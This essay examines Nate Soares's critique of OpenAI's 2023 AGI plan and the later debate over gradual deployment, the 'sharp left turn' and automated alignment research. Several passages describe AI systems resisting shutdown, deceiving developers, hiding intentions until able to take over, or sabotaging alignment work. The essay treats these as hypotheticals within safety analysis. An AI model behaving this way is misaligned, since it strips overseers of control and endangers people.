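# Nate Soares's line-by-line critique of OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"

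## Altman's plan, Soares's comments and how the document works

"Planning for AGI and beyond" is OpenAI's public account of how it plans to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, published it on 24 February 2023 (Bashir, *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, 2023), about three months after the release of ChatGPT. He had first sent a draft to readers inside and outside the company, including Nate Soares, who disagreed with much of it. On 14 March, Soares published his comments on the draft alongside the passages they addressed, and restated several of them more sharply.

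Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. In *I am Nate Soares AMA*, a June 2015 post on an online forum, Soares described MIRI's subject as the technical problems of long-term AI safety. He had become its executive director the week before, and he is now its president. Much of MIRI's work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Soares and Yudkowsky later wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the summary in 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), the book claims that the current path to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond the best human minds, will kill everyone.

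In the plan, OpenAI defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Altman starts from three principles: AGI should help humanity flourish; its benefits, access and governance should be widely and fairly shared; and developers should learn to handle massive risks by releasing less powerful versions first. The third principle is meant to address one-shot problems, in which the first serious failure cannot be undone, so the method has to work on the first attempt that matters. For the short term, Altman proposes gradual deployment (also called "continuous" or "iterative" deployment), which means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and learning from each. He wants models to be better aligned, and he wants AI to help people check other AI and later invent new alignment techniques. He also hopes for a global conversation about governance, benefits and access.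 He lists several institutional safeguards: a clause in OpenAI's Charter about assisting other developers instead of racing them, a cap on shareholders' returns, control by a nonprofit, and independent audits before new releases. In the long term, he expects progress to continue past the first AGI, possibly very fast once AI speeds up its own development. A misaligned superintelligence could then do grievous harm, and so could an autocratic regime with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

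Altman argues for gradual deployment partly because AI is hard to predict. Most expert predictions about it have been wrong, he writes, so planning "in a vacuum" is very difficult and a tight loop of release and correction is safer. In footnotes, he gives examples from OpenAI's history. The founders did not expect scale to matter as much as it did, and found that a pure nonprofit could not raise the money for it. They also first thought they should release everything, and now think that was a mistake. In another footnote, Altman writes that "many of us" think the safest combination is an early AGI followed by a slow takeoff, where takeoff is the passage from the first AGI to far more capable systems. Starting early would reduce the compute overhang, the available computing power that is not yet used for AI and could allow a sudden jump once someone uses it, and a slow takeoff would allow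 more time to solve the safety problem by experiment.

### How to read the critique

Soares went through 23 passages of the plan one at a time. For each, he gave Altman's draft, his own comment and the wording OpenAI published, with Altman's deletions in red and additions in blue. OpenAI published eight of the passages unchanged. Soares added a "blunter follow-up" to nine of the 23, in most cases because he thought the published text had not fully addressed his point. Altman asked him to withhold parts of the draft, so some entries describe the original sentence instead of quoting it. In one of these, Altman deleted a sentence on alignment research that Soares had criticised, and readers can see the criticism but not the sentence.

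These layers were written at different times, which matters for judging Altman's response. He had the original comments before 24 February and could act on them, but Soares added the follow-ups after the plan was published. The final wording therefore shows only how Altman handled the milder version of Soares's case. An edit made after a comment also wasn't necessarily made because of it. Altman's acknowledgements name nine other people and the OpenAI team as reviewers of the drafts, and any of them may have asked for the same change.

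MIRI (2023) posted Soares's critique on its blog on 14 March, the same day OpenAI announced GPT-4 (Capelouto, 2023). Soares does not mention the new model, and nothing suggests that he timed the post to coincide with it. But the announcement shows the plan's short-term method in use. OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" GPT-4, using lessons from ChatGPT and from its adversarial testing programme, in which people try to make a model misbehave (quoted in Willison, 2023).

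### From "human will" to "humanity"

The entry on Altman's first principle has all four layers and is a good example of how the document works. Altman's draft said that OpenAI wanted AGI to be "an amplifier of human will" and that he did not expect the future to be an unqualified utopia.

Soares agreed with the sentiment and objected to parts of the literal meaning. He did hope for an unqualified utopia, and thought superintelligent help might make one possible. He ruled out a world in which superintelligences puppet people through the motions of a good life, and he expected tradeoffs even in the best case, since people should stay free to make their own mistakes. (He then conceded that he did not expect humanity to do that well, so that Altman's sentence was, strictly, one he could accept.)

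Soares mainly objected to amplifying people's will. He wrote that a wonderful future is more fragile than what one gets by raising everybody's "power level" at once, and he compared the idea to spoiling a child, which is not the best way for the child to grow up. He seems to mean that what people want at the moment can differ from what would be good for them, and that more power widens the gap. Someone with a short temper and a stick does limited damage, but if every such wish, good or bad, had far more power behind it, the outcome would depend on how the wishes collided. Soares said he would fully support a different phrase, an amplifier of "all the best parts of humanity". He added that he eventually wanted AGIs that are people in their own right and friends to humanity, but that developers should avoid making the early ones people.

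Altman published "an amplifier of humanity". This dropped the word "will", and with it the claim that Soares disputed, but did not use Soares's replacement. The edit removed a definite position without stating another, since "humanity" can mean what people want, what they are capable of, or what is best in them, and a reader who holds any of these views can accept the sentence. The earlier wording resembled a line by OpenAI's founders, who wrote in December 2015 that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills". Soares quoted that line in MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015).

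In his follow-up, Soares called the new phrase an "applause light", forum slang for words that win approval without committing anyone to much. He wrote that he could endorse it on a charitable reading, and that the charitable readings essentially amount to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). This is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligence act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought better, had more time to reflect and had matured together as a society. The amplifier of human will in Altman's draft would make people's present wishes more effective, whereas CEV would act on what those wishes would become after better information and longer thought.

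Altman's draft has some merit here because it leaves the choice with living people, who can say what they want and complain when they do not get it. Someone would have to decide which parts of humanity count as "the best parts of humanity", and nobody has a procedure for working out an extrapolated volition. Humanity's extrapolated wishes might also fail to agree. Soares partly addresses these problems elsewhere in the post. He supports a superintelligence that acts on CEV and opposes a small group taking personal control of the world, but he adds that nobody should try to work out such a system under time pressure, or launch an AGI alone because they have convinced themselves that it acts on CEV. So he uses CEV to describe a good outcome, not to specify the first AGI that a company builds.

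Near the end of the post, Soares applies the same reading to Altman's statement that humanity should determine its own future. He marked the sentence "+1", shorthand for agreement, but explained that he was assuming it would amount to coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) once spelled out. Someone who took it to mean elections or public consultation would be agreeing to something different.

### What Soares praised, and his verdict

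Soares's original comments on nine of the 23 passages were entirely approving. He was warmest about Altman's statement that some people in the field think the risks of AGI are fictitious, but that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential", to which he replied "hooray". He also approved of the Charter clause, the cap on returns and the warning about misaligned superintelligence. He accepted the plan's sentence on misuse and accidents, but later added that he thought accidents were a much greater risk than misuse.

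Soares did not want this approval mistaken for confidence in OpenAI. Following up on a passage about growing caution, he explained that a "+1" did not mean he thought the company's culture had absorbed the point. He thought it likely that OpenAI would not live up to the plan's admirable phrases and was instead "on track to get everyone killed". He wrote that actions were what ultimately mattered, though he hoped that public statements like this would make the right actions more likely. Scott Alexander was also wary of fine words from an interested party. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, he compared the plan to an oil company's statement on climate change.

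Soares's prediction about everyone's death is the kind of sentence quoted most in this debate, but he gives no argument or probability for it at that point. The prediction depends on his specific objections to gradual deployment and to OpenAI's approach to alignment, so a reader who rejects those has no separate reason to accept it.

Soares wrote that Altman had deleted text and occasionally rephrased a sentence "so as to admit more models", sometimes including Soares's own, but had not engaged with the arguments enough to change his mind on the important disagreements. The "amplifier" edit fits that description. So does an edit to the third principle, where Altman changed "avoid" to "minimize" in describing how releasing weaker systems first would affect one-shot scenarios. Some edits went a little further in Soares's direction. He had called the draft's account of AGI's benefits an understatement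 and listed uploaded minds and interstellar probes among the things he expected from automated science. The published version adds a promise of scientific knowledge "that changes the limits of possibility". But Soares could see only the wording, and Altman may have weighed the objections at length and rejected them without the text looking much different.

### Earlier dealings, and how readers took the exchange

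Soares had earlier been less blunt about OpenAI. It launched in December 2015 with Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs. Soares, who had been talking with Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, wrote on MIRI's blog that he was excited to see OpenAI join the field and optimistic about the alignment research it would produce. In November 2021 he struck out that sentence and added a correction. He recalled that he had felt some cautious optimism "plus a bunch of pessimism", but had written only from the optimism. He said he had also meant to say that OpenAI was mainly in the business of making AI more capable.

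Soares went further in a comment under "AI #4", one of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's regular round-ups of AI news, writing that in 2015 he had mainly expected OpenAI to do harm. He had kept quiet because some people inside the organisation, whom he credited with the 2018 Charter, were trying to make it a force for good, and he did not want to undermine them with open hostility. He now thought the friendly post was a mistake, and said it had taught him to speak his mind plainly. Another commenter confirmed that Soares and Yudkowsky had told colleagues at MIRI at the time that Altman and Musk were making a tremendous mistake, so the account does not rest only on Soares's own memory, which could be self-serving.

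In August 2022, OpenAI published a short statement of its approach to alignment research. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares at MIRI, wrote a post with Soares's help expressing "strong support" for the decision to publish, although Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed with the approach. Bensinger also challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to state their plans. Soares responded similarly to Altman's essay, welcoming OpenAI's decision to write down its thinking but disputing much of it.

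Soares said he had hoped the comments would start more of a back-and-forth, and he blamed his own mildness when they didn't. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many people from MIRI's circle write, doubted this and suggested that Altman might not have realised Soares wanted a conversation. The commenter advised asking questions, even one as plain as "what do you think?", and proposing replacement text, which a busy author can accept more easily than a general remark. None of Soares's original published comments contains a question, which largely supports the commenter's view. The closest he came was asking Altman to spell out a vague sentence about when OpenAI would change its deployment plans. Sharper wording might have shown Altman how deep the disagreement went, but it would not by itself have made clear that Soares wanted an answer.

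On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do good, one reader found it inspiring that Altman sought criticism at all, and wished that factory farms would consult animal charities before opening. Another was frightened by how blasé Altman seemed, and wondered whether people who build AI for a living should be prominent in public debate about its safety. Others replied that it is hard to persuade developers to act more safely without letting them explain themselves, and that outsiders need to hear the arguments to judge them.

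Altman appears never to have answered Soares's post in public. In his acknowledgements he thanks Soares, along with Paul Christiano, a former head of OpenAI's language-model alignment team, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who were then on OpenAI's board. After Toner and McCauley had left the board, a commenter on the same forum argued that the list oversold Altman's relationship with Soares. By Soares's account, Altman had asked for comments and received them, and the contact ended there. The commenter took Soares's decision to publish as a sign that Altman had wanted to seem on better terms with his critics than he was, but allowed that someone at OpenAI might sincerely have wanted these people to see the draft. Altman thanks them only for reviewing drafts, which Soares did, and it would be a serious mistake to read this as Soares's endorsement.

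## Does releasing weaker systems first avoid a single decisive attempt?

Altman makes three arguments for deploying AI gradually. Developers learn from watching people use their systems. People and institutions have time to see what AI does, adapt to it, and regulate it before the stakes are high. And each new system changes the world less, because a slightly weaker one is already in use.

Either of these claims could be true without the other. A company might learn a lot from a product that society has no time to adapt to, and society might adapt well to chatbots while nobody learns how to control a superintelligence. The one-shot problem depends mostly on whether developers learn enough from weak systems to get the first dangerous one right.

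Altman's draft also said that a gradual transition lets OpenAI learn as much as it can from its deployments. Soares replied that developers can learn from the systems they already have through transparency and interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model and doesn't require a public release. Altman cut the clause about learning, but his third principle still relies on that idea.

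### The compute overhang argument

Altman's preference for an early AGI and a slow takeoff gives OpenAI a reason to hurry. If research stopped for ten years while factories kept making chips, whoever resumed it could immediately train a far larger model, and its abilities might jump past anything people had studied. If developers instead use the chips as they arrive, each advance has to wait for new hardware, and the final stage before superintelligence takes longer.

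Moving faster now leaves less time before AGI, so it helps only if the time gained during takeoff is worth more. One commenter on LessWrong guessed that a six-month pause now would mean losing about three months later on. By that guess, a pause is a mistake only if a month close to the danger is worth more than two months today. Another commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, but still favoured moving fast. This commenter supposed that acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival from 1% to zero if takeoff is fast whatever companies do, and raises it from 5% to 50% if overhangs matter a great deal. The commenter's case for moving fast depends almost entirely on the 50% figure, which was only a guess.

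Soares's post does not discuss the overhang argument, but it comments on Altman's later statement that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. The plan Soares had heard for slowing takeoff was to deploy continuously and hope to learn something, and he did not expect that to do much against a "foom", a very rapid rise in AI capability.

### Soares's objection

Soares wrote that continuously deploying weak systems does not help avoid the one-shot problems he predicts. Developers can learn from a weak system's failures because people survive them, but for the same reason these tests leave out the condition that matters most, an AI that could win if it turned against people. He added that the sharp change he expects is more or less unrelated to whether a company deploys continuously. If the change comes from how the technology works, a steady release schedule will not smooth it out.

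Altman conceded part of this when he changed "avoid" to "minimize", since the published sentence allows that some one-shot scenarios will remain. It does not identify them or explain how OpenAI would handle them. In his follow-up, Soares wrote that addressing them would take "a bunch more" than releasing weak systems, and that no leading developer seemed on track to acquire the rest.

He also suspected the policy was a rationalisation for continuing the "fun/cool work" of making AI more capable, work he thought was bad for everyone on balance. He offered no evidence about anyone's motives. His suspicion is a reason to check OpenAI's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

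### The sharp left turn

Soares said in his comments that he was noting his disagreement about sharp changes, not arguing for it. He had already given his reasons in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), where he predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities start to work well far outside its training conditions but its alignment does not. He imagines a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the world more or less alone. Its developers would not need to train it for these feats, just as evolution did not have to select people for rocket engineering before they could reach the moon.

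Soares's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and so gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them reproduce. When their descendants became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they did not make it their goal, but invented condoms and went on enjoying good food.

Soares argues that abilities carry over better than alignment because a system can learn the same lessons about thinking accurately from many different tasks. Enough training therefore pulls it towards general competence. But competence is compatible with almost any goal, and nothing similar pulls a system towards the goals its developers intended. Competence can also undermine their safeguards. An AI with nearly any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on, so its own reasoning works against a trained habit of accepting shutdown.

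He illustrates this with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AIs in video games and simulations. The AIs pursue objectives described in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft and answer moral questions correctly. The team decides that alignment was easy, but then one system takes the turn. It keeps everything it learned about reasoning well, but starts trying to avoid shutdown and deceives the team when that is useful. Soares expects real systems to improve on measures of alignment before the turn, which would give developers a false sense of security.

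This makes his prediction hard to test, as he admits. He calls it inconvenient that people who are sceptical now may remain so until it is too late. He says his mind could be changed by a better technical understanding of intelligence, or by seeing AI pass certain levels of capability without a sharp turn. He hopes to recognise those levels when he sees them but does not define them, so nobody can say in advance which release would count against his prediction.

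Some readers thought the evolution analogy proved little. One pointed out that humans are among the most successful species by evolution's own standard. Another argued that AI development will only partly resemble evolution, and that any working alignment method will exploit a difference between them, so the analogy alone cannot show that a given method will fail. The same reader asked why an AI should start pursuing goals coherently, for example by avoiding shutdown, before or around the time it becomes superhuman at science. If the scientific ability came much earlier, developers could study very capable systems that did not yet resist them. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. The reviewer attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will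 supervise AI, and ends up mostly pessimistic.

### How much early failures have to reveal

An example with invented numbers, which neither Altman nor Soares uses, illustrates their disagreement. Suppose that 20 independent kinds of failure matter once an AI is highly capable, and that each has a 90% chance of showing up earlier, in a system too weak to do irreversible harm. A developer can then expect to see 18 of the 20 in advance, but the chance of seeing all 20 is only 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one will probably first appear in a system that can do irreversible harm. If each kind has a 99% chance of showing up earlier, the chance of seeing all 20 in advance rises to about 82%.

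More releases help only if they raise that overall percentage. Suppose each of the 20 kinds of failure has an even chance of appearing in any one release. The chance that all 20 have appeared is about 28% after four releases and 92% after eight, which is roughly what Altman hopes for. But Soares expects failures that can appear only in an AI strong enough to overpower people. If even one of the 20 is of that kind, weaker releases won't reveal it, and the chance of seeing all 20 in time is zero.

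Real failures are unlikely to be independent, so finding one may expose others with the same cause. Developers might also foresee a failure they have never observed, or observe one and fail to fix it.

### Why not wait between releases?

Even someone who shares Altman's hope can doubt that OpenAI was acting on it. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten that a company serious about gradual change would release one AI, wait until society had adapted and alignment researchers had learned all they could, and only then release the next. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot the following February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought OpenAI was gradual only in the sense that it did not do lots of research in secret and release it all at once.

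He also argued that harmless chatbots "burn timeline", because they speed up progress towards dangerous systems. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their estimate for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031. That would leave alignment researchers eight years instead of twenty, though Alexander suspected the forecasters had overreacted.

Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its reasons, so he reconstructed some from debates he had heard. In the race argument, a responsible company should go at full speed now and slow down just before dangerous AI arrives. It is, say, two years ahead of less responsible companies and can use up that lead only once. Slowing down now would give researchers two more years to stop chatbots from saying bad words, while slowing down later would give them two more years to study systems that could invent superweapons.

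His version of the compute argument covers ideas as well as chips. People might cope with an AI of IQ 200 but not one of IQ 1000, so they want as long as possible between the two. If researchers find the easy software improvements now, later progress will have to wait for enormous computers, which are slow to build and hard to hide. Otherwise, an IQ 200 system might find those improvements itself and reach IQ 1000 before anyone notices.

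The fire alarm argument is that an AI will eventually do something, such as killing a few people with a drone, that is frightening enough to provoke a serious response. It would be better for this to happen five years before the extreme danger than five months before, and moving faster now might lengthen the time between the two.

Alexander was sceptical of all of these arguments. DeepMind thought it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI then thought the same, but within months Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models. The alignment researchers he spoke to were already fully occupied with existing systems. The arguments also require companies that race now to behave responsibly later, when the stakes and profits are higher, and governments to respond sensibly to a crisis. His point about leads weakens the race argument most, because a company that loses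 its lead cannot use it later. It weakens the compute argument less, because that argument requires only that somebody finds the easy improvements early.

Some LessWrong commenters had more sympathy for OpenAI. One thought that if humanity is in danger because it cannot iterate in the usual way, it is not crazy to conclude that people must find a way to iterate instead of working everything out from first principles. The commenter also wondered whether Altman was justifying what he already wanted to do, and believed that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. Another called OpenAI's reasoning self-serving but fairly solid. This commenter argued that language models may be the easiest kind of AI to align, because people can give them goals and read much of their reasoning in ordinary language. Slowing their development might let a more dangerous kind overtake them. A critic answered that companies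 were already building autonomous agents out of language models, so faster progress on the models would make the agents more capable too.

### OpenAI's 2025 statement

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explicitly bases its case for gradual deployment on continuous progress. The company once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. If that were so, developers could practise only by treating weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers can make each system safe by learning from the one before, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

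Soares had already accepted a version of this premise. He marked "+1" beside Altman's statement that the first AGI will be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", but still predicted sharp changes. He disputed whether safety methods that work at one point on the continuum will keep working further along.

OpenAI allows for some doubt about this. It calls insights from earlier models and other training methods "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might test it in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. This is more specific than the 2023 plan, in which Altman said OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. When Soares asked him to spell that out, Altman added only the words "around continuous deployment". In its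 2025 statement, OpenAI still did not say what evidence would trigger such restrictions, and referred readers to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its rules for measuring severe risks and choosing safeguards.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025), agreed that gradual deployment was helpful for the time being, given proper precautions, but thought OpenAI was far too confident that progress would stay continuous. GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 had each seemed to him a plausible example of sudden change. He worried most about future changes in which safety methods stop working just as failures become much more dangerous. He thought the two would probably happen together, because greater capability can cause both.

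Mowshowitz also drew a different lesson from GPT-2, which turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's caution looks silly in hindsight, but nobody knew that beforehand. A limited release let OpenAI find out while it could still switch the model off, which would have been impossible once anyone could copy it. Mowshowitz thinks gradual deployment is worthwhile only if developers use it partly to decide when to stop. By that standard, a company's willingness to hold a model back matters more than how many it has released.

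OpenAI had called the release of ChatGPT a Rorschach test, saying that people judged it harmful or useful depending on whether they expected sudden or continuous progress. Mowshowitz thought this missed the release's main effects. ChatGPT set off a surge of spending on AI, brought OpenAI money and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. These effects could speed up the race even if each model were only slightly better than the last.

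### Continuous progress and the first critical try

Yudkowsky and Soares made the one-shot problem central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide the future into Before, when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals, and After, when a superintelligence would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try. Developers have to align the AI Before, and that alignment has to last into After.

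Some reviewers thought that gradual progress solved this problem. In *More Was Possible* (2025), Clara Collier objected that the book relies on a fast takeoff but hardly mentions it. She argued that people will get more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. Yudkowsky had once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but she observed that it had spent plenty of time there. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff, but she did not believe they could work without some radical discontinuity.

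Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, made a similar case in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). He found the book too "binary". He wrote that AIs become superhuman at different skills at different times, so no single moment separates Before from After. He added that people who use AIs for defence also become more powerful as the AIs do. He expected many accidents and harmful outcomes long before an AI could kill everyone.

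Yudkowsky replied in the comments on Barak's post that people can learn from their failures Before, but a failure After kills them, and that a smooth path between the two does not remove the need for alignment to carry over. The book's online supplement, which another reader quoted there, compares the problem to making your co-worker Bob the dictator of a country. You could first make him mock dictator of a town, but he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so his good behaviour there would not show what he would do with an army.

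Barak answered that there would be many generations of Bobs, who would work as interns, then managers, then perhaps mayors, with real power at each stage. For all of them to seem perfectly helpful until the last one took over, they would have to hide their intentions flawlessly while still making mistakes at other tasks. He thought this very unlikely. If things went badly, he expected it to be because people "had many shots and missed them all".

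The reply is that the early Bobs may be the wrong ones to study. One commenter supposed that AIs learn to hide their intentions reliably at some level of capability, and become able to take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then catch only the schemers below the first level, but would need methods that also worked on AIs up to the second. Another reader disagreed, granting that the two situations differ but thinking this alone proves little, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

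Barak also asked what evidence from current AI would change his critics' expectations. One suggested failure rates close to zero on the safety tests that today's models can pass, with no lying in their written reasoning and no deleted codebases. The critic wrote that developers, who say they will keep such problems under control, should show that they can before going further. This test is useful because it applies to existing systems, but the critic said that even success would probably not change their overall view. Soares's argument also implies good results before the turn.

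*Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), by Max Harms of MIRI, gives the fullest answer to Collier. Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid detected so late that people have only one chance to deflect it. Everything they know about spacecraft is relevant, but they can't try again, because the consequences of a miss would be global, lethal and irreversible. He agreed that going slowly helps and that a long period with weaker AIs would probably improve alignment research. But he argued that when an AI tries to take over and fails, people get practice on an easier problem without gaining experience with an AI that could succeed.

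Harms is right that if anyone ever builds an AI that could take over, there has to be a first time, but that doesn't show that the first attempt will fail. The chance of failure depends on how much people learned from the earlier systems, as in the example of the 20 failures, and smooth progress could lower it a great deal.

Collier argued along these lines in her reply to Harms. She withdrew her most extreme wording about an intelligence explosion, but denied that an AI becomes able to take over at some fixed level of intelligence, because its chances also depend on slow laboratory experiments and on how people and other AIs respond. She expected a wide range of systems that would outperform human experts but could not overthrow humanity alone. Her main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares were too certain. They had set out to prove that no current plan could work, while she thought gradual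 progress gave people a fair chance, though no guarantee. She said she would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*.

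## Can alignment be improved step by step, with AI doing part of the work?

The benefit of gradual progress depends on how developers use the time. OpenAI's plan was to train models on human judgements, use AI to help people evaluate work that is too hard for them to judge alone, and eventually hand most alignment research to AI. Altman gave this plan only a few sentences in 2023, but Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu had described it at length six months earlier in OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022).

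### From human feedback to automated research

The method starts with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers and choose the better ones, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Developers then adjust the first model until it produces answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used this to turn GPT-3, which continued a piece of text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions, and then used it for ChatGPT. People preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a model 100 times larger that hadn't been trained this way. The training took about 20,000 hours of human feedback and less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT still failed to follow some simple instructions, wasn't always truthful and did not reliably refuse harmful tasks.

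Human feedback works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Few can find every flaw in a large codebase, and a model that learns from approval may learn to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI therefore trained models to help people check answers. When one model wrote critical comments on its own summaries, people found 50% more flaws on average.

OpenAI knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, so it aimed to build a system that could do alignment research better and faster than people, who would mostly review the results. OpenAI was relying on its belief that evaluating such research is "substantially easier" than producing it.

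### Soares's objections and the deleted sentence

Commenting on Altman's sentence about the move from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, Soares wrote that this approach would not address a lot of important "notkilleveryoneism" work, slang for preventing AI from killing everyone, as opposed to making chatbots polite. He did not list that work there, but elsewhere in his comments he recommended interpretability research. OpenAI had conceded some of this in its 2022 statement. It wrote that it was underinvesting in interpretability and robustness, and that the hardest parts of alignment might have nothing to do with training on feedback.

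Soares also objected to using AI to align AI. Altman's draft had a sentence referring to the 2022 statement, and Soares commented that this approach "basically doesn't work unless the early systems are already very aligned". Altman deleted the sentence, but the plan OpenAI published still proposes using AI to help find new alignment techniques.

Soares did not spell out his reasoning, but the difficulty is that a misaligned assistant could recommend a training method with a hidden flaw, or overlook a flaw in its successor. If people can't judge the assistant's work without its help, they have to trust it before it has solved the alignment problem.

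Leike, Schulman and Wu had raised this concern too, writing that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous unless properly aligned. They thought this less likely than Soares did, because an assistant needs human-level skill only in the relevant subjects, and they expected such a system to be easier to align than one much smarter than people. They added that language models do not pursue goals of their own "out of the box". That argument is weaker now than it was in 2022, because developers now train the same models to work as agents.

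### The ratio of safety to capability

In his draft, Altman called it a false dichotomy to discuss safety and capabilities separately, since OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. Soares agreed that the two were connected, but thought capabilities were far ahead of alignment. If capabilities stopped improving now, he wrote, researchers would have many years' worth of alignment work to catch up on. He expected everyone to die if developers kept the current ratio of capabilities to alignment, "or even a slightly better one".

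The published plan adds a sentence saying it is important "that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases". Among the edits, this is the closest Altman comes to accepting one of Soares's main objections. But Altman did not say how much the ratio should rise or how to measure it, and Soares had already said that a slight improvement would not be enough.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose developers need 30 units of safety by the time capability reaches 100, and have 4 units at capability 40. If they gain 1 unit for every 10 points of capability, they will reach 100 with only 10 units. Doubling the rate gives them 16, still 14 short. They would need about 4.3 units for every 10 points. A pause also helps, because safety can improve while capability stands still. If researchers added 2 units a year during a pause, they could make up the missing 14 in seven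 years.

Altman could reply that a pause at capability 40 would soon become unproductive, because some problems appear only in stronger models. Soares thought researchers could still learn plenty from existing models. Neither estimated how much safety would be enough, and without such an estimate nobody can say what ratio to aim for.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI described something like the doubled rate. He wrote that models were, by several measures, becoming more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He wanted alignment to improve faster and did not expect AI to achieve that alone. He thought AI could help with the many rounds of experiments still needed, but would not be a "magic bullet".

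### MIRI's challenge and Leike's case

In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, a post supporting OpenAI's decision to publish, Bensinger described the approach as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". He also argued that a plan was worth having even if Soares and Yudkowsky disagreed with it, because writing one makes an organisation state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice contradictions and revise the assumptions as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan. Soares guessed that individuals there had their own plans but had not agreed on one.

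The post also asked readers to criticise OpenAI's plan before MIRI did. One reader paraphrased the plan as building an AI "to make us smarter" and then trying again. The same reader wanted OpenAI to publish predictions that could prove its assumptions wrong, and to set up a procedure for changing course if they did. When another reader asked about MIRI's own plan for solving alignment, a MIRI staff member replied that it didn't currently have one. This is less damning because MIRI was not building AGI, but OpenAI's critics had no alternative method ready for it to adopt.

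Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment work, gave five reasons for optimism in a December 2022 blog post, which Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism* reprints. First, AI had developed in a favourable direction, since language models learn about human values from text, whereas the game-playing agents researchers had once expected would know little about them. Second, his team needed to align only a system good enough to out-research them, not every future AI. Third, evaluation is easier than generation. Fourth, researchers could measure their progress and iterate. Fifth, language models would be clever enough to do useful research. He also insisted that developers must show that each new system is sufficiently aligned, rather than leaving others to show that something had changed.

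Much of the argument depends on the claim that checking work is easier than doing it, which Leike repeated to 80,000 Hours in 2023. This is plainly true of many tasks, such as sudoku. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is good. A method for controlling a superintelligence is especially hard to check, because its most important test comes when someone uses it on one.

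### The Superalignment team

OpenAI made automated alignment research an official goal in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team would first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of compute. Leike and Sutskever wrote that existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

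The team also had a partial answer to Soares's worry about trusting the early systems. It would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether its methods caught them. This can expose a weak method, but a model that researchers misaligned on purpose may be easier to catch than one that became misaligned in a way nobody had thought of.

OpenAI promised its Superalignment effort 20% of the compute it had already secured, to be used over four years. That amount was fixed, so it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total compute as the company bought more chips. Leike said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the effort's deadline was mid-2027.

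Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after forming it. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. Fortune reported that month, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that its compute had never come close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more.

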